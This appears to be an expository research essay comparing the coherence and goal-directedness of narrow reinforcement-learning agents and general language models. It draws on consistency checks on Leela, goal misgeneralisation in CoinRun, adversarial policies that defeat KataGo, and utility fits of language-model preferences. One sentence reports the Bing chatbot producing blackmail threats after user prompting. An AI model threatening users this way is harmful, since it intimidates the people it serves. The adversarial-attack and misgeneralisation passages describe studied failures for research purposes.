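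Some apparent losses are also not losses. AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly away and come home. The passenger isn't worried, having wanted the trip. Someone watching an AI system go round in circles has the same difficulty, since the system might value the journey. (Rohin Shah presses this point further and objects that any behaviour at all fits some utility function.)

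Gustafsson tries to rule this out by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. That helps with people, whose interests are fairly familiar, but with a machine an observer has to decide what it could reasonably care about before calling its behaviour a mistake.

The argument also has a more basic limit. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences. A pre-trained language model that continues any text it is given may have no such preferences, in which case the argument gives no reason for it to become coherent, however large it grows.

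### Selection for competence

An agent with cyclic preferences may never try to fix them. As one commenter on *Why Not Subagents* points out, every trade satisfies the preference the agent has at that moment, so it may not care that it keeps returning to where it started. The commenter expects advanced agents to avoid such behaviour because something outside them, such as a training process, has penalised the losses. For forecasting, this makes selection the more important of the two arguments, because it does not require the system to notice its inconsistencies or want to remove them.

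Developers want systems that can handle longer and longer tasks, and a longer task gives a system more chances to undermine itself. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step works against the others. A system with a 1% chance of such a failure at each step succeeds about 37% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance succeeds about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the second system's success rate falls to about 37%, and the first system almost never succeeds.

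Real agents can often catch and repair a mistake, so the actual penalty is smaller than the figures above. But to catch a mistake, a system has to keep track of its aim and see that a step works against it, which is part of being goal-directed. Training that rewards recovery therefore tends to make systems more goal-directed. Solving a problem that nobody has solved before also requires goal-directedness. The system can't recall an answer, so it has to split the problem into parts it can solve and keep the results consistent with one another.

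This argument is stronger than the one from exploitation because the pressure plainly exists. But it is weaker in another respect, because the pressure is to reduce failures of every kind, not just those caused by incoherence. A developer can raise the success rate by giving a model better tools or more knowledge, or by adding a separate program that stores the plan and checks each step. With such a program, the whole system stays on track, but the model inside it may be no more coherent than before.

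Ability can also make up for waste, as Sohl-Dickstein grants. A system that does twice as much work as its rival but undoes a third of it still achieves a third more. Other things being equal, selection favours a version that wastes less, but a developer with limited time may gain more by making the system more capable.

The pressure towards coherence is also uneven, because training can penalise a contradiction only if it affects something that someone measures. A coding agent that deletes its own work will fail its tests, but training will probably not penalise a model that prefers one distant political outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, because the model never has to choose among them.

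### What this view predicts for narrow and general systems

On this view, a narrow agent starts out more coherent because its training penalizes self-defeating moves. Pre-training does not penalize such moves in a language model, and some of the text the model learns from was written by confused and inconsistent people. Later reward training on long tasks should close the gap. A sufficiently capable general system should be at least as coherent as a narrow one, because it too will have lost the habits that made it perform worse.

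The prediction is easier to defend for goal-directedness within a task than for preferences across all tasks. A system that compares outcomes in pairs has more chances to contradict itself as its range grows. Ten outcomes contain 120 groups of three, each a possible cycle of preferences, and a thousand outcomes contain about 166 million. A system that gives every outcome a number avoids these cycles. A general system would have to develop something like that common scale, while a Go program gets one from the rules of the game.

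Mazeika and colleagues found that a single utility function fits larger language models better than smaller ones. This finding is the main empirical support for this view, and it suggests that a common scale for ranking outcomes may be forming. But selection does not obviously explain it, since developers do not usually reward a model for how it ranks the states of the world used in the study. The common scale might instead come from the training text, or from a general improvement in how larger models represent what they read.

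Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful machine may still go in circles where avoiding them is too hard to compute, but that it would look coherent to humans, even if a more capable examiner could detect the circles. By that standard, evidence against the view would be a general system that completes long and difficult work yet keeps making self-defeating choices that an ordinary person can spot, in tasks where those choices make it fail.

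## The view that the two kinds of system cannot be compared directly

Both views so far assume that a Go program and a chatbot can be placed on one scale of coherence, and they disagree about which is more coherent. A third group doubts that such a scale exists, or thinks that the usual measures of coherence apply so differently to the two kinds of system that comparing their scores reveals little.

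### Any behaviour fits some goal

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that a system can maximise a utility function without pursuing any goal in the ordinary sense. His argument depends on letting the function assign value to whole histories, the full record of what a system observed and did. Suppose a robot's motors are wired to a random number generator, so that it twitches all day. If the function assigns 1 to each twitch the robot makes and 0 to any other movement it could have made at that moment, the robot earns the highest possible total. The academic who pays $60 to end up with the original contract also maximises a utility function, if that function gives the highest value to making exactly those switches.

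The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* summarises Shah as arguing that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviour is not goal-directed. Its author accepts the logic but thinks Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

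If any utility function will do, the Go program, the chatbot and the twitching robot all get full marks. A useful comparison has to restrict which goals count, and the restriction can decide the result. Take a robot on a track with two squares, left and right. At each step it can stay or switch, and it always switches. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which compares how well a goal predicts the moves with how well guessing does, the robot's score depends on what its goals may be about:

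- If they may be about the moves themselves, "switch every time" predicts everything the robot does. It scores 0.69 per step, the maximum for a two-way choice.
- If they may be about only which square the robot is on, it scores 0. A robot that liked the left square would stay there, but this one leaves the left square as often as the right.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. Their solution is to measure goals about things other than the system's actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions. Either approach deals with the twitching robot. A list of every correct twitch is as long as the record of the twitching and doesn't help to predict future twitches,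 whereas "win the game" is short and helps to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

This reply works well for Go, where the rules define which result counts, but it is harder to apply to an assistant. Suppose half of a model's users ask it to sort a list from A to Z, the other half ask for Z to A, and it always complies. Measured against goals about the finished list alone, the model scores 0 for goal-directedness, because it produces each order equally often. If the goal can also mention the request, it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that a measure must include the instructions a system receives to capture its full goal-directedness. A tester who considered only fixed final results, as would suit a Go program, would conclude that a perfectly obedient assistant has no goals.

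Measured goal-directedness also depends on how demanding the goal is. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a windy grid towards a target while avoiding a cliff. The researchers enlarged the target in stages and scored the best policy for each version. Goal-directedness towards the official reward fell as the target grew, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that reward. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if those were its only goal. A request for a friendly email is like the large target, because so many emails would satisfy it that writing one is little evidence of pursuing that goal.

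*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that goals come in finer and coarser versions, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. A Go program rewarded only for winning may give away points to make a narrow win safer, so it can look fully directed at winning and badly directed at winning by a lot. The paper also objects that the standard formal model has one agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. Go programs have opponents and assistants have users, and once each side's choices depend on the other's, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. (A tester can get round this by fixing the opponent's policy, which is much easier to do with a Go player than with a human user.)

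The paper concludes that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it does not rule out comparison. Although a car's fuel consumption depends on the route, drivers can still compare two cars on the same route. They can't say which car is more economical without specifying the kind of driving, and claims about coherence need the same qualification.

### One goal against hundreds of choices

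A test of a Go agent usually concerns one goal, winning. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models about 510 outcomes in 30 categories, according to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026). A longer list of outcomes allows more possible preference cycles, so the size of the test can affect how coherent a system appears.

Suppose every group of three options has a 1% chance of forming a cycle. Five options contain 10 such triples and 20 options contain 1,140, so the chance of at least one cycle is

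5 options: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

20 options: 1 − 0.99¹¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99999

These figures are only an illustration, because they treat the triples as independent, when all triples containing both A and B share the choice between them. But the two systems are equally reliable on any one triple, and a tester who checked only whether each had any cyclic preferences would probably pass the first and almost certainly fail the second.

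The obvious remedy is to report the rate per triple, which is 1% in both cases. This rate can also be compared with chance. Three two-way choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a system that tosses a coin for each choice has a rate of 25%, however many options there are.

The remedy works only if the triples are equally hard. A system might pick the better of two clearly different options 99% of the time but choose at random between options of nearly equal value. Its choices would form a cycle about 1% of the time with three clearly different options, and 25% of the time with three nearly equal ones. The same system could therefore get either score, depending on which options the test uses.

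Ajayi and colleagues' results show how much a language model's measured coherence can depend on the topic. They used a language model to write stronger and weaker versions of a statement, giving a ladder of seven statements, and kept 100 ladders whose order passed their checks. They then had 16 model configurations choose between each rung and 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the options in reverse order half the time. A ladder passes against a fixed statement if the model never chooses a higher rung less often than the one below it. For the nine configurations without reasoning, the average pass rate was 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. For the seven with reasoning, it was 39% and 89%. The researchers suspect that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That would make them least coherent on contested topics, which a Go program does not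 face.

Even a pass rate like this one depends on the length of the test. A seven-rung ladder has six steps up, and a dip at any step fails the whole ladder. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a dip, 74% of seven-rung ladders would pass but only 54% of thirteen-rung ones. So a fair rate has to be calculated per step, the smallest unit that can go wrong.

Researchers can use rates to compare how consistent the two systems are within one task, but not to determine whether a language model's many tasks serve a common goal.

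### Model, character or conversation

AlphaZero plays both sides of its training games, so half the moves in each game work against the other half. Nobody calls this incoherent, because the natural unit for judging coherence is the player of one side. A language model has no unit that is equally natural to judge.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a pre-trained model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. It illustrates this with the game of 20 questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, without having picked an object at the start, and when the user gives up it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well.

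Shanahan and colleagues think the same holds for the character a chatbot plays. It keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. A character can appear to have goals, but the simulator, they argue, has no goals or agency of its own. If so, a low coherence score for the whole model may describe a mixture of coherent characters. Suppose a model plays three characters equally often, and they rank three holidays as follows:

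| Character | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | Mountains | Sea | City |
| Swimmer | Sea | City | Mountains |
| Museum-goer | City | Mountains | Sea |

Each character's preferences are transitive, but a tester who pools their answers finds a cycle in which the model chooses mountains over sea, sea over city and city over mountains, each by two to one.

The best reply is that companies shape how the simulator behaves before they release it. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about pre-trained models, and they note that companies use prompts and further training to give their products a friendly, helpful and polite persona. They also point out that a chatbot could commit to an object in a game of 20 questions by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models now write such text before they answer. Ajayi and colleagues cite later work suggesting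 that personas correspond to stable representations inside the model, which would make them more than surface behaviour.

Their results seem to support the reply. The pre-trained version of the model GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of their ladder tests, and the post-trained version, with reasoning off, passed 79.5%. But the researchers scored the pre-trained version by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, so a drop from 0.52 to 0.51 could make it fail a ladder. A post-trained model that gives the same answer in all 20 trials at every rung produces a flat line, which passes. A less strict measure is how closely a curve that only rises or only falls can fit the results. On that measure, the two versions scored about the same (0.964 for the pre-trained version and 0.957 for the post-trained one, where 1 is a perfect fit). Some of the gap in pass rates may therefore come from the scoring.

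A model trained towards one character can still take on others. In February 2023, users drew threats of blackmail and declarations of love from the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on a version of GPT-4. The reply is strong enough to justify treating an assistant as one agent under its normal prompt, but not under every possible prompt. Researchers who mix prompts in a study should say so.

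### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To be compared directly, both systems would have to do the same task and pursue the same goal, chosen in advance and defined by results. They would also have to face the same number of decisions and options and be scored in the same situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment.

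A direct comparison also requires tasks of matching difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids to reach a goal square. It chose the best move less often when the grids were larger or had more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The researchers showed the model the whole grid because language models, including leading ones, did badly and kept doubling back when they could see only part of it. With a partial view, it would have been hard to tell a model that navigated poorly from one that was not pursuing the goal.

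A task may be more familiar to one system than to another even if it is equally difficult for both. When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door to open, the language model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The prompt had explained keys and doors, and keys usually matter in the stories and games described in a language model's training text. A maze agent that had never encountered a key would have no reason to go after one. A tester would have to decide beforehand whether such a detour counts as incoherence.

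Finally, a study would have to fix the prompt and the temperature, a number testers set to control how random each choice is. The grid study used a temperature of 0.7, and Ajayi and colleagues used 0. A higher temperature can make the same model less consistent from run to run. Breadth of training can't be held fixed because it is the difference under test, but a study could include several systems of each kind, so that the effect of one model's size or design isn't mistaken for an effect of generality.

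## How coherent narrow reinforcement-learning agents are

In experiments on chess, Go and simple video games, narrow reinforcement-learning agents behave very consistently in ordinary situations. In unusual ones, some skilfully pursue the wrong goal, and others lose to opponents that amateurs can beat. The evidence for their coherence is therefore mixed, although people who compare them with language models often take it for granted because each agent learned from a single reward.

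### Chess positions that should score the same

The best chess programs play far better than people, so a person can rarely tell whether a program has judged a position correctly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead compared a program's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

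They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The team used four checks:

- *Board transformation.* If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.
- *Position mirroring.* White and Black swap set-ups, and everything else stays the same.
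- *Forced move.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the expected result.
- *Recommended move.* Playing the move that Leela rates best should hardly change the expected result either.

The first check used 200,000 randomly generated positions, and the others used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Leela searched 400 nodes (possible later positions) each time, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than a given amount.

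| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but they can lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put the chance at zero, because it allowed White to checkmate.

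These failures also weaken the claim that an agent with a numerical ranking can't have cyclic preferences. Suppose Leela scores position P at 0.3, a rotated copy of P at −0.1, and another position, Q, at 0.1. It then ranks P above Q and Q above the rotated P, which is the same position as P. The ranking is free of cycles only if Leela gives every version of a position the same score.

Leela's learned network is much less consistent on its own than when combined with search. With a single node, which amounts to no search, the score changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of recommended moves. That share fell to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200.

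Random sampling also understates how badly the program can fail. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest gaps. Against a version of Leela with 1,600 nodes, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

### The same method applied to forecasts

The team then applied the method to two language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They wrote 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants and took the median of several answers to each. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer. A forecast of how many people will have climbed Everest can't fall from one year to the next. Finally, the answers should obey Bayes' rule:

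P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

The team scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The team asked the identical question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. The figures for Bayes' rule are high partly because of how the team scored them. The score was the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

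GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check, though only slightly on Bayes' rule. When GPT-4 was prompted to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of strong violations fell to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose to 17.3% on reworded ones.

GPT-4's rate of 12.5% for reworded questions is about 20 times Leela's 0.6% for transformed boards, but this ratio doesn't show how much more consistent the narrow agent is, partly because the scales differ. Leela's scale runs from −1 to 1, so if draws are impossible, a gap of 0.2 in the probability of winning is a gap of 0.4 on Leela's scale. Adjusting for this would put Leela's rate somewhere between 0.09% and 0.6%, which would make the contrast look even larger.

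Other problems with the comparison are harder to correct. A rotated board is exactly equivalent to the original, but two wordings of a question may differ slightly in meaning, even though the team checked them by hand. Leela was also far better at chess than any human, while the language models were probably worse than people at forecasting, so the gap could come entirely from skill rather than generality. The amount of computation matters too, and it isn't obvious whether Leela with one node or with 400 is the fairer match for a language model that reasons briefly before answering.

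Fluri and colleagues declined to compare Leela's failure rates directly with those of Stockfish, another chess engine, even on the same positions. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it finds a forced checkmate, while Stockfish does so whenever its confidence is high enough, which inflates the gaps between Stockfish's scores. Chess engines' scores are even less comparable with forecasts than with each other.

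Another of their results suggests that a narrow task can make a language model look more consistent. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo short criminal records and asked whether each suspect should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail but granted it when they made the record worse. They attribute this fairly low rate to each case having few facts, which makes a simple rule easier to apply. The result is only weak evidence because they counted reversed decisions here rather than gaps between probabilities. Still, the language model was just as general in this test as in the forecasting one.

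A better comparison would test both kinds of system on chess. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studies how stable language models' chess evaluations are under geometric changes, which is much closer to the test used on Leela. Researchers would still need a defensible way to match the amount of computation each system uses.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on it with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

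This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Sohl-Dickstein's warning that a training objective may no longer apply in a new setting fits this case well. But the agent doesn't look like a hot mess, because the goal "go right" predicts its behaviour well.

The team tested this interpretation on a small grid. They calculated how likely a path would be if it came from an "agent" heading for some square, and how likely if it came from a "device" following a rule with no goal. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

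P(agent, given the path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

where p_agent and p_device are the probabilities of the path under each explanation. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved got a probability of 0.9999, as did one that always found the goal. A policy that had memorised a single route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, got 0.07. On this test, pursuing the wrong goal is just as goal-directed as pursuing the right one.

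The CoinRun agent is a less clear-cut case, because the coin still seems to have influenced its behavior somewhat. Even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, the agent missed a moved coin less often than a policy that couldn't see coins would have.

The agent's two parts, the actor and the critic, also learned different goals. The actor chooses the moves, and training uses the critic's estimates of future reward to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour is coherent on its own, but it conflicts with the critic's estimates of what is valuable.

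In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where it was useful to pick up every key. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect keys it could never use before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The language model GPT-OSS-20B made similar detours towards a useless key, but the narrow agent learned the habit from its own reward. A goal of collecting keys explains most of the agent's behavior, but its attempts to reach the pictures look more like confusion than pursuit of a goal.

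On balance, these experiments show agents that behave coherently but pursue goals their developers didn't choose. They also show that testing an agent only in familiar conditions can fail to show which goal it is pursuing. On the training levels, "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall" all predict the same moves, so a measure of goal-directedness would give the agent the same high score for each.

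More varied training often fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the problem and proposes a different training objective. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end and misses that coin still averages a reward of 9.99 out of 10, so training on average reward does little to correct it. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward it could have got. On the unusual level the regret is the full 10, so training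 that minimises the worst expected regret gives that level much more weight. The paper proves that this objective is robust to goal misgeneralisation in the class of situations the paper models.

Goal misgeneralisation is also not fully defined. It requires the agent to act in a goal-directed way while earning low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low". An agent that runs to the end and picks up a third of the coins on its way might or might not qualify.

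### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The failures in Go are more surprising because the programs play the same game, under the same rules, as in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

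In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The trained opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which the team estimates makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

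The opponent otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

Amateurs beat the trained opponent, that opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat those amateurs. This cycle in who beats whom doesn't mean that KataGo has cyclic preferences. It can prefer winning to losing in every game and still have a weakness that only one opponent exploits.

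KataGo also seems to be trying to win when it loses in this way. For most of the game it typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and often that estimate collapses only one move before it loses the ring. More search makes it win more often, as one would expect of a program that aims to win but misjudges the danger. Its main problem is therefore its judgement, rather than its goal as with the CoinRun agent. To predict KataGo's moves, an observer has to know both that it aims to win and that it wrongly believes the ring is safe.

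The blunder is also highly repeatable. If an agent makes the same mistake in game after game, most of its error is a steady bias, so it would probably score low on Hägele and colleagues' measure of error-incoherence. A superhuman program can therefore fail badly and predictably without being incoherent in that sense.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker every time. But after further training, a new version of the attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and beat the December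 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 steps.

For the second defence, the team trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A newly trained attacker won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make new attacks harder. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The resulting program lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 steps.

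Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses, so neither side learns to exploit them. If they are right, narrow training can itself leave gaps in an agent's competence, because an agent can practise a single game without facing every kind of opponent.

Later work suggests that agents in other games have similar problems. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in seven small environments, including simplified poker, against an adversary that could remove some of their available actions. In one family of poker games, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. This is weaker evidence than the Go results because the adversary changed what the agent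 was allowed to do, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker only made legal moves.

Neither result shows that narrow agents are less robust than general ones. Tseng and colleagues note that language models and image classifiers also fail on inputs chosen to fool them, and they had expected a robust system to be easier to build for Go.

### Measuring goal-directedness in small environments

In small environments, researchers can replace judgements about what an agent is "trying" to do with a calculation. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, in full maximum-entropy goal-directedness, predicts the real agent's moves from those of an imaginary agent. In state s, the imaginary agent chooses action a with probability

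π_β(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, allowing for how the imaginary agent will act later. The number β sets how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, a very high β makes it choose the best action every time, and a negative β makes it avoid the goal. The score is

goal-directedness = largest value, over all β, of E[ sum over decisions of ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

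where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the real agent does. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, give cheese a value of 1 and no cheese a value of −1. The best β is then log 2, or about 0.69, because the imaginary mouse goes to the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. That gives the score of 0.19.

To find the best β in a larger environment, a program compares how well the real and imaginary agents achieve the goal. It raises β if the real agent does better, lowers it if the real agent does worse, and repeats until they match. The team tried this on the 40-square windy cliff grid, making an optimal policy act at random between 10% and 90% of the time. As expected, its goal-directedness fell towards zero as the randomness increased.

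Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a different approach and don't begin with a particular goal. They ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimisation at all:

G(π) = P(π, if someone draws a reward at random and finds a best policy for it) / P(π, if someone draws a policy at random)

A score of 2 means the policy is twice as likely to come from optimising a random reward as from a random draw, and a score of 1 is no evidence either way.

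On the two-square track, the robot can stay or switch on each square, so it has four deterministic policies, and a random draw picks each with probability 1/4. Suppose first that the random rewards depend only on which square the robot is on. The best policy is then to go to the square with the higher reward and stay there. "Go left and stay" is best half the time, so it scores 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. "Always switch" is never best, so it scores 0.

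Now suppose that each of the four moves has its own random reward between −1 and 1, and that only the robot's long-run average reward matters. Always switching is best if the average reward of the two switching moves is higher than the reward for staying on either square. This happens with probability 7/24, so "always switch" scores (7/24) / (1/4), or about 1.17. The table compares these results with maximum-entropy goal-directedness for goals about squares, when the robot is equally likely to start on either square.

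| Policy | Maximum-entropy score per step | G, rewards for squares | G, rewards for moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go left and stay | 0.69 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Go right and stay | 0.69 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Always stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures agree when the goals concern squares. But Xu and Rivera's measure also depends on which rewards are allowed. It could also give a low score to an agent that single-mindedly pursues one very peculiar goal, because a policy scores highly if it is best for many different rewards. Xu and Rivera partly address this with a version that rewards only a few states or moves, which favours policies that plan ahead for a distant payoff.

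Working through every possible reward soon becomes impossible, so the researchers estimate G with a classifier. They train it to distinguish optimised policies from random ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a policy a probability p of being optimised, then G = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. In tests on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states each, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was. Optimised policies tended to keep moving and to reach more states.

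Neither calculation is practical for a program like KataGo. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure may take too much computation in large environments. The precise scores therefore come from agents on tiny grids, and superhuman agents have to be judged by consistency checks and the games they lost.

Xu and Rivera tried to extend their approach to a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies to predict every token in solutions to maths problems and others to predict one randomly chosen token per solution. They treated the second kind of training as similar to training with infrequent rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when it had been trained on models that were themselves trained on a different set of problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens per solution between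 the two.

This result shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because predicting one random token doesn't require a model to plan ahead or bring about an outcome. The classifier's score for Llama and the value of G for a robot on a track have the same name and formula but measure different things.

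## Whether language models' preferences become more consistent with scale

On the most common test, larger language models have more consistent preferences. Their choices form fewer cycles, and a single utility function predicts those choices better. On stricter tests, consistency is less regularly related to size, and in one of them the middle-sized model of a family did better than the largest. The results differ mainly because the studies use different definitions of inconsistency.

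### From forced choices to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They made a model choose between two outcomes at a time. In most experiments, they asked about each pair ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers could vary. They then recorded how often the model chose each outcome, such as the kayak in 14 of 20 answers.

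Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about. It began with random pairs and estimated each outcome's utility from the answers. It then favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar estimates and had appeared in few questions so far.

The estimates come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of one fixed number. Each choice then works as if the language model drew one value from each curve and took the outcome with the higher value. The chance that it chooses x over y is

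P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, a pet parrot has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.6 and the divisor is √1, so the chance of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If the parrot's variance were 3.5, the divisor would be 2 and the chance would fall to 62%.

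A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares. In the fitted model, the outcome with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, so the fitted preferences can't contain a cycle. If the language model's real preferences contain one, the fitted model must get at least one pair wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested the fit on answers about pairs of outcomes they had not used to produce it. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the fit correctly predicts which outcome the model chooses more often. It doesn't measure how well the fit predicts the strength of a preference. If the fit predicts that the model will choose the kayak 73% of the time, the prediction counts as correct whether the model chose it 55% of the time or every time.

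### What improved with scale

Across 18 open and 5 proprietary models, held-out accuracy rose steadily with scale. Larger models also chose the same outcome more often when a question was repeated or its options were swapped. The rate of preference cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.

The last two results are partly the same result. Suppose a model has a stable ranking of three outcomes but chooses the better one in any pair only 73% of the time. If a tester draws one answer for each pair, the chance that the three answers form a cycle is

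0.73² × 0.27 + 0.27² × 0.73 ≈ 0.20

If the model chooses the outcome it ranks higher 99% of the time, the chance of a cycle is about 1%. The cycle rate can therefore fall from 20% to 1% just because the model chooses the higher-ranked outcome more reliably, with no change in the ranking. This probably applies to the rate Mazeika and colleagues report, which they describe as the probability of cycles in sampled preferences. Held-out accuracy is better evidence that the ranking became more orderly, although it also falls when answers are close to 50–50.

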